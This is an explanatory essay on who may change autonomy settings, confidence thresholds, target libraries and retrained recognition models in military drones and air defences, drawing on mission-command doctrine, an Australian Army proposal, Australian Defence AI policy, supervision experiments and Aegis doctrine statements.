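# Delegating changes to autonomy settings and mission parameters to tactical commanders and operators

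## What can be changed in an autonomous system, and who may normally change it

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as a drone or an air defence battery, that carries out some of its functions without needing a person's approval each time. Its behaviour depends partly on its design and partly on settings that people choose before or during a mission. These settings include where it searches, what it may treat as a target, how certain an identification must be, and whether a person must approve each shot. Armed forces have to decide which settings a tactical commander (the officer in charge of a company, a battery or a ship) or an operator at the controls may change, and which belong to a higher headquarters, a laboratory or the manufacturer. People close to the fighting are usually the first to notice that a setting no longer suits the situation, but they are badly placed to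 test what a new one will do.

In an invented example, a captain commands a patrol of armed drones that hunts enemy supply trucks in a river valley. Last night the drones found little, and she wants four changes before they fly again. First, she wants the drones to fire without an operator approving each shot, while the operator watches and can stop them. Second, she wants to lower the confidence level at which they flag an object. Third, she wants to add a new type of enemy fuel tanker to the list of things they look for. Fourth, enemy crews have begun to drape their trucks in netting that the drones' camera software does not recognise, so she wants the software retrained to recognise it using last night's pictures. Her technician also suggests changing what a drone does when it loses its radio link. It now flies home, but he could rewrite a few lines of code so that it keeps searching.

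An autonomy setting fixes which functions a system performs without asking a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, meaning each attack on a target. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it. A mission parameter is a value that someone sets for one task, such as the area, the duration, the permitted types of target or the confidence threshold. The software gives each object it detects a confidence score and treats the object as a target only if the score reaches the threshold. Mission parameters normally come with an approved range, tested and authorised in advance, within which a user may change them.

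The list of things to look for is a target library, which is data that the software consults. The technician wants to rewrite the control logic, the rules or software that turn what the drone senses into what it does. The part that recognises trucks in pictures is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than, like ordinary software, from rules a programmer wrote.

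Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system can have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. They want anyone who calls a system "autonomous" to specify which functions they mean, and within what limits. The captain's drones already fly and search by themselves, and only firing requires a person. The official United States definition of an autonomous weapon depends on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

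The same two writers, both at the US National Defense University, later drew up a scale of five levels in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). At the lowest level, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At the third, the system carries out constrained tasks while a person oversees it and can step in. At the fourth, it selects and executes actions within a defined set of missions, and people keep "upstream authority", meaning that they design the system and authorise it beforehand. The scale is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it illustrates why settings matter. The further up it the captain moves her drones, the more of her judgement has to go into the settings, because nobody will exercise that judgement at the moment of the shot.

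### Five classes of change

The four changes the captain wants and the technician's idea fall into five classes, which differ in how they affect behaviour that testers have already checked.

| Class of change | Example from the patrol | Effect on tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approved mode | Letting the drones fire while an operator watches | Leaves it intact, if testers tried that mode in similar conditions |
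| Adjusting a value within an approved range | Lowering the confidence threshold | Leaves it intact, though the number and kind of errors change |
| Replacing data or a target library | Adding the new fuel tanker | Leaves the software alone, but the drones react to objects they used to ignore, so the new entry needs its own test |
| Changing control logic | Searching on after the radio link fails | Can produce untested behaviour |
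| Retraining or replacing a model | Teaching the camera software to see through the netting | Can produce untested behaviour, even towards objects that the old model recognised correctly |

*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, written by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, draws a related distinction between flexible forces, which can pick from a fixed menu of options, and adaptable forces, which can create or modify options. It also counts picking from the menu as adaptation when a change in the enemy or the surroundings prompted the choice. That is a reasonable test of whether an army is keeping up with its opponent, but it is less useful for judging risk. Whatever the captain's reasons for a change, a drone in an approved mode behaves as it did in testing, and a retrained model needs new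 tests.

Testers cannot try every combination of settings. If a drone has ten settings with five positions each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and a test programme will sample only a few of them. Results from open farmland may also be a poor guide to performance in a town. Approving a range therefore means judging that untested combinations will behave like the tested ones near them. That judgement is usually sound for a setting like patrol duration, but it is less reliable for settings that affect each other, such as the threshold and the firing mode.

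Data is the awkward class because changing it can alter what the drones do even though the software stays the same. If the captain adds a tanker to a list, and the tanker has much the same outline as a milk lorry, the drones will start to flag milk lorries. She may nevertheless feel that adding the tanker is a clerical job.

Models are harder still. West and colleagues recount a training exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The training data contained nobody moving like that, so the software did not recognise them as people. West and colleagues argue that the Marines would have had less success on later days if the system's owners had retrained it overnight. This is untested but plausible, and it explains why a commander would want the power to retrain a model. But retraining adjusts numbers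 throughout the model. Pictures of netted trucks may teach it to recognise netting, but may also change the scores it gives to haystacks, market stalls and trucks without nets. Only retesting the model on the old material would reveal those changes. West and colleagues want updates to reach the field ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, which leaves little time for such a test.

Hardware can change too. In a NATO exercise that West and colleagues describe, jamming cut the control links to a unit's robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted other radios and an optical link overnight. A new radio does not by itself alter what a machine classifies as a target, so it raises a narrower set of questions than the five classes do.

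### A small adjustment to a threshold

The lower threshold sounds the most harmless of the captain's requests. It is a number inside an approved range, and she can change it from a tablet. West and colleagues briefly mention a similar adjustment that a force might make between missions, increasing detection sensitivity in periods of higher risk.

Suppose the drones will see 1,000 objects in the valley tomorrow, and 20 of them are military targets. The other 980 are farm vehicles, cars, sheds and so on. A strict setting finds 80% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. A loose setting finds 95% and wrongly flags 5%.

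| Setting | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | All flagged | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | about 10 | about 26 | 62% |
| Loose | 19 | 49 | 68 | 28% |

The loose setting finds three more targets and wrongly flags 39 more other objects, or 13 for each extra target. Most people who hear "95% detection and 5% false alarms" do not expect that nearly three-quarters of the flags will be wrong. The reason is that targets are rare. If p is the share of objects that are targets, d the rate at which the system finds them and f the rate at which it wrongly flags anything else, then the share of flagged objects that really are targets is

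pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p at 2%, the second term in the bracket is large even when f is small. If the same drones fly on the same loose setting over an enemy depot where 200 of the 1,000 objects are targets, they flag 190 targets and 40 other objects, so 83% of the flags are right. An officer who approves a range for the threshold without asking where the drones will fly therefore cannot know the consequences of her approval. A captain who moves the search area from the depot to a village changes the error rate among the flagged objects without touching the threshold.

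The effect of the 49 wrong flags depends on the firing mode. With a human in the loop, an operator reviews every flag. At half a minute per flag (another invented figure), this takes him 13 minutes at the strict setting and 34 minutes at the loose one, where he may start to hurry. With a human on the loop, each wrong flag becomes an attack unless the operator notices the error and stops the attack in time. The two changes might each be acceptable alone, but the captain asked for both on the same evening.

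The strict setting may still be the wrong choice, because it misses four targets where the loose setting misses one, and three more missed ammunition trucks may mean deaths among the captain's own side. Lowering the threshold moves danger from her soldiers to whoever owns the 49 other objects, and raising it does the reverse. The phrase "periods of higher risk" does not specify whose risk is meant. An engineer can supply the two error rates, but how much danger each group should bear is a question of command and law, even when the answer is set as a number on a slider.

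### Mission command and the orders around it

Many armies already have a doctrine, called mission command, for letting the person on the spot decide. A superior states the purpose and limits of a task, and the subordinate chooses how to carry it out. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers had seen that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote the approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888. Historians dispute this account, and some date the real beginning to reforms after 1858. There is less dispute about the reasoning, which is that war is uncertain, plans soon fail, and no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat demands.

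Mission command has critics inside the military. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, object to treating it as the natural way to command, since it is one of several. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best, and they list factors that favor control higher in the hierarchy (strategic risk, complex problems, and cases where learning by trial and error would do serious damage) and lower down (speed, poor communications, and a need to adapt). Their test doesn't settle who should set the captain's threshold, because she understands the valley while the engineers who tested the drones understand the error rates. This is one reason people dispute whether mission command can extend to the settings of machines.

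Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted. The captain's superior might write, "Stop fuel reaching the bridge before Friday, and keep the road open for civilians." This lets her improvise. If the enemy moves fuel by boat, she can watch the river without asking. She can also see that a setting which flags every milk lorry would defeat the aim of keeping the road open for civilians. The drones don't understand the purpose of the order, so she has to translate it into a threshold, a list and an area.

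Rules of engagement are narrower and more binding orders that set when, where, how and against whom forces may use force, and who may authorise it. *Counterair Operations* (2019), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles, describes the rules as a way to pass legal limits and political aims down to units. Everyone must follow them once commanders have issued them. The doctrine also warns against making the rules so tight that crews hesitate and wait for approval from above. It cites Operation Southern Watch, the patrols over southern Iraq, as a case where the rules heavily restricted the use of deadly force against Iraqi air defence sites, but senior officers interfered very little in how crews flew each mission.

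The rules of engagement may forbid the captain from using a mode that is available on her tablet. For example, her brigade may require a person to approve every shot even if the manufacturer has thoroughly tested supervised fire.

Engagement authority is the power, held at a stated level of command, to order an attack on a target. In American air defence, the area air defence commander, who runs the defence of a whole theatre, may delegate this authority to a control and reporting centre, the radar and control post for one sector. According to the Air Force, that centre may be the lowest tactical level to hold it where aircraft are hard to identify.

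The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the force of doctrine, lists three separate air defence authorities: to identify, to commit and to engage. Roughly, these cover deciding what an object is, assigning a weapon to it and ordering the attack. The same distinction applies to drones. Software that flags a truck has identified it, and a drone that turns towards the truck has carried out the commit step. An autonomy setting can delegate either of these steps to software while a person keeps the authority to engage.

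Air defenders also use a quick way of tightening or loosening fire across many units at once, the weapons control status, which has three positions:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything that they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at what they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

Commanders can delegate the power to set this status as far down as the tactical level. The right of self-defence applies under every setting, although the Air Force notes that it may not extend to defending others. In the terms of the table above, the status resembles an approved mode for people. It is chosen from a fixed set that crews have trained on, and it changes what they may shoot at without changing the weapon.

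### Authority to use a weapon and authority to alter it

All of these instruments govern how a system is used. Permission to fire a rifle does not include permission to file down its trigger mechanism. West and colleagues make the same point about robots, writing that mission command encourages soldiers to adapt how they act but does not authorise units to modify their hardware or software. They see this as a gap and want to close it, so they have no motive to exaggerate the freedom that units now have. Their evidence is Australian, and other armies may be less strict in practice than their written rules.

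Practice differs between services and weapons, but the captain could ordinarily make perhaps two of the four changes she wants. She may choose among approved modes and adjust values within approved ranges, as far as her orders permit. A specialist cell would prepare and check the new entry for the target library. Engineers and the manufacturer would handle the netting, and would disapprove of the technician's few lines of code. Annett and Giordano propose a similar division in their 2025 essay: system architects write the underlying logic, operational commands define mission parameters and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system in real time. This division is clear about the underlying logic and real-time intervention, but it does not settle who owns a target library or a model that someone retrains during a campaign.

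Software also blurs the line between changing a weapon and changing the rules for its use, which was clearer with hardware. Suppose headquarters orders weapons tight, and the drones' operators count an object as hostile once the software has flagged it. On the strict setting, about 10 objects that are not targets become open to attack. The captain then moves the threshold to the loose setting, and the number rises to 49. Headquarters' order is still "tight", and an engineer would not say she had altered the weapon. Yet she has loosened the rule on what her unit may attack, and her superior may not know it.

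Jammers show the drawback of the opposite policy. West and colleagues imagine one whose frequency band and power the operator cannot change. If the enemy moves its drones to another frequency, the jammer is useless until someone far away changes the settings. This is a good argument for wide approved ranges on a jammer, but a weaker one for wide ranges on a targeting threshold, where a wrong value can kill people who have no part in the fight.

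Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to her for how they use the authority, and she remains responsible for what they do. The Army also expects the higher commander to identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, as far as possible before delegating a task. Applied to the drones, this would mean that the limits of the threshold are set by someone above the captain who has seen the error rates and is prepared to answer for them. However, the doctrine concerns people and their orders, and it gives that officer no guidance on how to judge a model.

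The law limits what any of them may do, whatever their rank. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. A weapons review is a state's check of whether it can lawfully use a new or changed weapon. Few lawyers would reopen a review because the captain had switched modes, but a retrained model may no longer be the weapon that the reviewers assessed.

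## An Australian proposal to extend mission command to autonomous systems

West and three co-authors want mission command to cover changes to equipment as well as to tactics. They propose in the *Australian Army Journal* that authorised people in tactical units should be able to alter settings, software and even models between engagements. The proposal is not Army policy, and much of it describes units, trades and procedures that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) does not have.

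West and colleagues reviewed current ADF doctrine and found no authority, process or expectation for tactical changes to autonomy settings, mission parameters or control logic. The Army's doctrine describes a credible land force as adaptive, and its robotics strategy provides for rapid updates to equipment in service, but they found no framework for making such changes during operations. Without one, a captain might leave a useless threshold unchanged because she has no explicit permission to alter it, while another might let her technician rewrite the code because no rule forbids it. Even people who dislike the proposed remedy could agree that an army should decide who may make these changes before a war.

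According to *Aligning for advantage* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the Australian Defence Force needs more mass than it can afford in crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, and its workforce is small. Autonomous systems are the cheaper way to get that mass. Among other things, the report recommends that Defence update its guidance and concepts. The question of who may change a machine's settings will come up more often as the number of machines grows, because if each soldier looks after more machines, each will have more settings to manage.

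### How a change would reach the field

West and colleagues propose that units change their systems between engagements, because they consider changes during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology. Waiting also gives people time to check a change before anyone relies on it. But the paper's argument for waiting is technical, so it would weaken as the technology improved.

If the whole scheme existed and the captain's drones missed the trucks under netting, an analyst near the front would search the drones' recordings for them. Each drone would have saved its video, sensor logs and mission results in a standard format. The search would be hard because the log has no flag for a missed truck. Someone would have to learn from another source that a truck was there, or watch hours of video in which the software found nothing.

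A specialist would then label the pictures and retrain the model, either in theatre or with help from a laboratory at home. The new version would have to stay within boundaries approved in advance. West and colleagues suggest permitted types of model, limits on inputs, and ranges for mission parameters. Staff would try the new version on a local test rig or in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the system, before loading it onto the drones. Only authorised users could make the change, and they would leave an auditable record. West and colleagues want the ADF to be able to do all this within 24 to 72 hours, up to a day longer than the ideal they give elsewhere.

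Whether three days is enough depends mostly on what the testers prepared beforehand. To be 95% sure that the new model wrongly flags fewer than 1% of milk lorries, they need to test it on about 300 pictures of milk lorries without a mistake. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A computer can run the test in minutes if somebody collected and labelled the pictures last year. The netted trucks are harder to test because they are new. If the captain's analysts can spare 12 pictures of them for testing and the model recognises all 12, it might still miss more than a fifth of such trucks in the field, even if the pictures show 12 different trucks rather than 12 frames of the same one.

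West and colleagues considered making every robot adaptable on its own, but they preferred to give this work to a new specialist unit that would support the whole force. The unit would include AI technicians, robotics engineers and software integrators, and might issue updates daily, much as signallers change their cryptographic keys. The ADF already has a similar unit for electronic warfare, which sends new threat data to deployed aircraft. But the ADF has no uniformed machine-learning or data engineers, and West and colleagues point out that the civilian economy has no established trade for maintaining deployed military models either.

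Most of the power to change a machine would therefore go to specialists working beside the captain, and only some to her. The article does not define their relationship, so it is unclear who would decide if the specialists considered the new model unsafe and the captain wanted to fly it that night. West and colleagues want "authorised users" to have authority at the point of need, but they do not say what rank confers it or who can revoke it.

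Some of their seven recommendations cover procurement. Contracts would require open interfaces, standard onboard computers and tools that let the ADF update a system without the manufacturer. A platform that needs weeks of validation before anyone can change its mission behaviour would count as unfit. They also want software and model updates to go ahead without full re-certification. This is sensible for a patrol route but much less so for a model that picks out targets, and the article sets the same timetable for both. Their proposal for a store of methods that Defence has already tested and approved is better. A unit that needed a different way of detecting vehicles could take one from the store. Replacing a model would then be more like choosing an approved mode, at least where the store's tests resembled conditions in the valley.

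### The sources behind the three examples

West and colleagues illustrate the need for their proposal with three episodes, which they say show how quickly forces can compromise AI systems and how quickly they can train them in response. Their sources support the claim about the speed of compromise better than the claim about the speed of training.

The Marines' contest with an AI camera did take place. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes it, drawing on a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which runs advanced research for the US military, had a squad of Marines walk around in front of its system for six days to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and the system detected none of the eight. Besides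 the somersaults and the cardboard box, the news article describes a Marine who held a fir tree in front of him. It doesn't mention the single-file walk that West and colleagues report, or anyone retraining the system afterwards.

Their claim that an overnight update would have caught the Marines the next day is therefore a guess. The software had learned to recognise walking from six days of recordings, and one day's recording of two people somersaulting is little to learn from. The Marines could also have thought of another way to evade it by morning. The researchers knew exactly what their system had missed because the Marines were on their side, but an enemy who gets past a sensor usually keeps it secret.

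The Ukrainian example is closest to the proposal. According to West and colleagues, Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on small drones in mid-2022, soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, and a software patch restored the drones within days. Neither of the two sources they cite contains this episode. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, describes an archive of two million hours of drone video that could be used for training. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, confirms that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain models to cope with decoys and camouflage, but also reports that in 2022 no enterprise product could analyse drone footage and classify Russian equipment.

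Volunteers may still have done what the article describes, since a small team could have built something that neither source covers. But the story needs a better source to be used as evidence for a timetable. The nearest documented figure is for microphones used to detect incoming drones. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the engineers need about a week just to collect enough recordings of it.

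West and colleagues treat the Ukrainian example partly as a warning, because nobody outside the unit checks a patch that soldiers arrange with friendly programmers, and neighbouring units may fly different versions of the same drone. The Army issues engineering instructions for vehicles so that a modification in one workshop does not make a truck unsafe, and West and colleagues want an equivalent for software.

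The third example, in which technicians replaced the radios on robotic vehicles overnight during a NATO exercise, has the weakest support. The article cites Allied Air Command's *Czech Armed Forces complete training in simulated electronic warfare environment*, which describes an exercise with about 200 soldiers and almost 50 aircraft and pieces of ground equipment. Pilots and radar operators practised working through jamming and false video, but the account includes no robotic vehicles or overnight refit. A second citation, from November 2023, concerns anti-jamming technology that the United States and its allies were testing. It probably refers to the software in the U.S. Army's *New AI-Enabled Technology Developed by Vanderbilt, 101st Airborne Deployed for Training* (2023), which lets a radio network sense jamming and avoid it. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that soldiers had used that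 software at an exercise in Hohenfels, Germany. The software adjusts the network in ways its designers provided for, which is different from technicians replacing a vehicle's radios during an exercise.

None of this makes the proposal wrong. Opponents do find ways around models, and engineers do retrain them. But there is still no evidence that a deployed unit can go from a missed target to a tested replacement model in three days. The electronic warfare unit is a better precedent than any of the three stories, although it sends data, not a retrained model, to aircraft.

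### Coalitions, the grey zone and the 2026 policy

West and colleagues accept that forces should not always adapt this quickly. They single out coalition operations and those in the grey zone, meaning hostile activity between states that stays below open armed conflict. In both, legal frameworks may be stricter and technical support more limited, so they want commanders to apply the scheme selectively, according to the mission and the risk they can tolerate.

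This brief caution points to large problems. Suppose the captain's drones serve under an allied brigade whose staff agreed to their use after seeing the old model's test results. If her specialists load a new model on Tuesday night, the staff will have agreed to a model the drones no longer use. The allies' governments may also have set national caveats, which are limits a state places on what its forces may do in a coalition, and an ally could pass target data to a model it would have refused to support. In the grey zone, a drone that wrongly attacks a fishing boat could start a war.

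The paper then argues against applying its own caution too freely, because an army that permits adaptation only in a major war will enter that war without having practised it. This is a good point, but exercises can provide much of the practice. Soldiers can retrain a model every night on a training range without the risks of combat.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, released in March 2026, apply to all AI that Defence researches, buys or uses, including AI in weapons. They contain no rule about who may change a setting in the field, but they require every AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is accountable for what its AI functions do at its current life-cycle stage. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, few of whom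 will be in the field with the drones.

An Accountable Officer may delegate authority down the chain of command, but must document the delegation and remains just as accountable. The officer must also ensure that each system has a suitable "control model", such as a human in the loop or on the loop, and that users' training matches the risk. Someone far above the captain must therefore decide whether she may let her drones fire under supervision, though that officer could approve both modes in advance and let her choose.

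Retraining is more difficult because a new Accountable Officer takes over when a capability moves from one stage to the next, such as from acquisition into service. The previous officer must first document the capability's risks, limitations and controls and pass them on. A model that specialists retrain at the front is in service and in development on the same night, and the Australian Department of Defence does not settle whether retraining counts as a return to development. If it does, somebody may have to hand the drones over and take them back overnight, with the required documents. If it does not, the officer who accepted the original model's risks is accountable for a retrained model that he has never seen. The department also requires staff to seek early legal advice on whether AI in a weapon needs a weapons review, which would take up more of the 72 hours.

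The obvious solution is to approve boundaries in advance, and on this point the policy and the proposal are quite compatible. The Accountable Officer would accept the risk of anything within the boundaries, and the unit would stay inside them. Boundaries for a confidence threshold are easy to write down, for example 0.7 to 0.9. Nobody can write a comparable range for the numbers inside a neural network, because nobody knows what most of them do individually. The boundary for a model has to describe its behaviour, for example that it must flag no more than a given share of civilian lorries in a standard set of pictures. The officer would in effect be approving a test, so the value of the approval would depend on the quality of the test.

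### Trusting people to change machines

"Extending mission command to autonomous systems" can mean that commanders trust their subordinates to change machines' settings, or that commanders give machines a purpose and let them work out how to achieve it. West and colleagues argue for both and often don't make clear when they are moving from one to the other, but an army could accept either alone. For example, it could let a captain retune simple drones that follow fixed scripts, or field a drone that interprets broad orders but forbid anyone below brigade to alter it.

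The case for trusting tactical commanders with autonomy settings is strong. Armies already let captains make decisions that kill, and it seems that a captain who may call for artillery near a village can be trusted to adjust a drone. She sees the enemy's new netting days before a laboratory does, and each day of waiting means missed trucks and perhaps casualties among her own soldiers. If she has no lawful way to adapt her drones, her soldiers may well adapt them anyway, without tests or records. Allowing changes within limits and logging them would then be safer than prohibiting them.

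However, mission command relies on commanders trusting that their subordinates are competent at the task they are given. The U.S. Army's doctrine lists competence first among its seven principles, followed by mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A colonel leaves a captain to run a river crossing because she has trained for years to do it and he has watched her do it. Hardly any captains have comparable experience of choosing a threshold for an autonomous system, and hardly any colonels could judge whether they had chosen well.

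The commander's mistakes would also be harder to see. If she sends a platoon up the wrong side of a hill, she will know within hours. If she sets a threshold too low, the people harmed may be lorry drivers who cannot complain to her, and the number of vehicles destroyed will look like success. Mistakes could spread further too, because a bad model goes to every drone that receives the update, whereas a bad order usually affects only the people who receive it.

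West and colleagues have answers to most of this. Their specialists would supply the competence the captain lacks, the test rig would catch some errors before anyone flew, and the audit record would help find others. They also want combat leaders to learn enough about autonomy settings and the behaviour of AI to understand the risk of an update. These measures help more with thresholds and other values than with a retrained model. Testing a value can produce a table of error rates that a captain could learn to read, but a retrained model's worst errors may be ones nobody thought to test for.

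Annett and Giordano's stricter division of labour would let the captain stop her drones at any time but not lower their threshold. This would protect civilians such as milk lorry owners. It would also leave decisions about the threshold to people who may not hear about the netting until next week, and the captain's power to stop a drone is of little use when the drone finds nothing.

Another objection is that senior commanders could use the same networks to take authority away from the tactical commander. Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, described a four-star general who spent two hours watching live drone video of a compound, ordered the strike himself and then chose the size of the bomb. Video links had let him do a captain's job, and he was proud of it. Changing settings from a distance is even easier, because a headquarters that can send an updated model to a hundred drones can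 also send them a new threshold. Its staff will be tempted to do so after the first bad strike.

The Australian scheme needs data to flow from tactical units to central analysts, and models to flow back from central stores. West and colleagues want this so that units can adapt faster, and it may help them do so. It may also leave a tactical commander choosing from a short list of options that someone else revises every night.

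Jamming limits a general's ability to interfere with the drones' settings, because he cannot adjust drones he cannot reach. Central control is sometimes right, however. By Hill and Niemi's test, control of a recognition model may well belong with a laboratory that has footage from twenty valleys, and control of the search area and timing with the captain. A sensible army would centralise some settings, delegate others, and record which are which, so that a worried general could not quietly take control of them all.

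### Giving machines intent

West and colleagues also propose that robots should accept commands that state intent instead of rigid scripts. They give the example of a commander who, after a new assessment of the threat, tells a robot clearing a route to put speed before stealth. They mention several ways to build this, including "goal reweighting".

Suppose that a robot can reach a bridge by road in 20 minutes, 15 of them in view of the enemy, or through woods in 50 minutes, 3 of them in view. Its software adds the total time to the time in view, multiplied by a weight w, and takes the route with the lower score:

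- Road: 20 + 15w
- Woods: 50 + 3w

With w at 4, which favours stealth, the road scores 80 and the woods 62. The lower score wins, so the robot goes through the woods. Lowering w to 1 represents "speed before stealth". The road then scores 35 and the woods 53, so the robot takes the road.

Translating an order into a weight is useful and much quicker than writing out a new route, but it falls far short of conveying commander's intent. If refugees had filled the road since morning, a lieutenant with the same order would see them and reconsider, because he knows why his captain wants to reach the bridge and what she would not do to get there. The robot's calculation doesn't account for refugees unless someone has foreseen them and added a term. Intent of this kind is still a mission parameter, and the person who sets the weight is doing the part of the job that mission command leaves to the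 subordinate.

The best argument for going further is that the link to the operator often fails. A jammed drone cannot receive new instructions from its commander. It can fly home, follow a script that may no longer suit the situation, or act on some representation of the mission's purpose. When the first two options are poor, even a crude representation could save the mission and perhaps some civilians. One commander may also have to direct far more machines than she can instruct individually.

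Software that works with ordinary language has made this idea less fanciful. Given the order "keep the road open for civilians", a current language model can infer that destroying milk lorries would defeat the purpose, even though the order doesn't mention them. The harder question is whether one sensible interpretation is a reason to rely on the next when the enemy is trying to cause a mistake.

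Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, a paper for the Association of the United States Army, compared mission command with the control of armed robots. Several of the doctrine's principles are hard to apply to machines. Mutual trust develops between people who know each other, whereas a commander's trust in a drone can only be a prediction of what it will do, and the drone cannot trust the commander. Shared understanding comes from common training and from conversation, in which subordinates can say that a plan is bad. Disciplined initiative means departing from an order to serve its purpose, but an engineer who saw a drone depart from its orders would normally ground it.

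The most serious difference between a lieutenant and a machine is accountability. A superior can leave a lieutenant free to act partly because the lieutenant will have to explain himself, and may face a court if he has acted criminally, but nobody can punish a drone. The Australian Department of Defence likewise says that staff cannot transfer accountability to a technology. If machines receive more freedom, the people responsible for them must answer for more decisions that they did not personally make.

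Supporters of the idea can reply that being able to predict a system's behaviour is enough. Armies rely on dogs, fuses and autopilots without a shared understanding, and they could rely on a drone with a good enough record. Supporters can add that mission command has never removed responsibility from the superior, who already answers for subordinates she cannot see. Both replies have force, but they work best for tasks that recur often enough to produce a record, and intent matters most in new situations.

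Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" to keep people responsible for actions that happen too fast, or over too long a period, for anyone to supervise. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records which treatments he would accept or refuse if he later became unable to decide. Under Devitt's proposal, people deliberate before a mission, while there is time, and record what an autonomous system may do in given future circumstances. A drone operating out of radio range would then act under an authorisation that named people had worked out beforehand.

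The captain could use such a directive to deal with the lost radio link. She and a lawyer might agree that a drone that loses contact over the depot may search for another ten minutes without firing, but that one that loses contact over the village must fly home. This is far better than a few lines of code from her technician. Unlike goal reweighting, it also makes clear who made the decision.

The medical comparison has limits. A patient's directive concerns his own body, but the people in the village have not agreed to anything. An illness may also take a course the directive did not mention, and then someone at the bedside has to interpret the directive. The drone has no one with it to do that. An instruction to do nothing in circumstances the directive does not cover would work only if the machine could recognise those circumstances. The software that ignored a cardboard box with two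 Marines under it would have had trouble doing so.

An advance control directive therefore does more to ensure responsibility than good judgement. It fits naturally with approved boundaries, since both consist of decisions that people make in advance and machines apply later. Neither enables a machine to recognise, as a lieutenant could, that the situation has changed and that his captain would want something else.

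### Experiments with calling plays

For two decades, psychologists have tested a way of instructing machines that is less detailed than a full script but more detailed than a statement of intent. The operator calls a "play", as in team sports, which is a ready-made pattern of behaviour such as guarding a border or circling an opponent. The machines fill in the details, and the operator can then adjust the play.

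In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) ran three experiments on the method. Participants played RoboFlag, a computer game of capture the flag between two teams of simulated robots. They supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, direct control of the robots' routes, or both.

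In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and people succeeded more often and finished missions faster when they could call plays. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how general an instruction could be and in whether it went to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they controlled four robots, but not when they controlled eight.

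The result with eight robots matters most for delegation. The freedom to choose and adjust settings helps operators only while they have attention to spare. After that, each extra option is another thing to consider, so the captain with 68 flags to review may be better off with fewer sliders.

RoboFlag is an old game with no civilians in it. In a newer outdoor study with real robots, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the workload of one commander who directed a swarm of ground and air robots at an urban training site of the US Department of Defense. He called up tactics for the robots to carry out instead of steering them one by one. The researchers estimated his workload from body sensors and other measurements, combining five components into a total.

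The commander completed his missions, and the authors conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots. However, they also estimate that his workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. These results come from a single trained commander, and other people might do better or worse.

Both studies concern choosing and adjusting behaviour that designers had already built and tested. This part of the Australian proposal has the best experimental support and needs the least new authority. Neither study tested whether an operator in the field can choose a good confidence threshold for a weapon, or judge whether a model that specialists retrained overnight is fit to fly. An experiment on the threshold would not be hard to design. Researchers could give captains the error tables, change the share of real targets without telling them, and count how many noticed.

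## Aegis warships, where the captain sets the rules for automatic fire

US Navy ship captains have set the conditions for automatic fire since the 1980s. Aegis is the combat system that runs the air defences of American cruisers and destroyers, and the first cruisers to carry it entered service in 1983. Its radar follows objects in the air, and its computers keep a record, called a track, of each object's position, speed, altitude, heading and identity. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can follow more than 100 objects at once, which is more than a room full of people could assess during an attack.

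The ship's officers tell Aegis how to react to these tracks by writing doctrine statements, which are if-then rules. If a track meets a statement's conditions, the system takes the specified action, which can range from alerting an operator to launching a missile. Despite their name, these statements have little in common with doctrine such as mission command.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat system manuals, describes a function of this kind, which lets people adjust the system's automatic reactions by manually entering doctrine. The manuals must give a crew the technical information it needs to write doctrine for its own ship. With narrow exceptions, they must not recommend how to use the system in a fight, which leaves that decision to the ship's officers.

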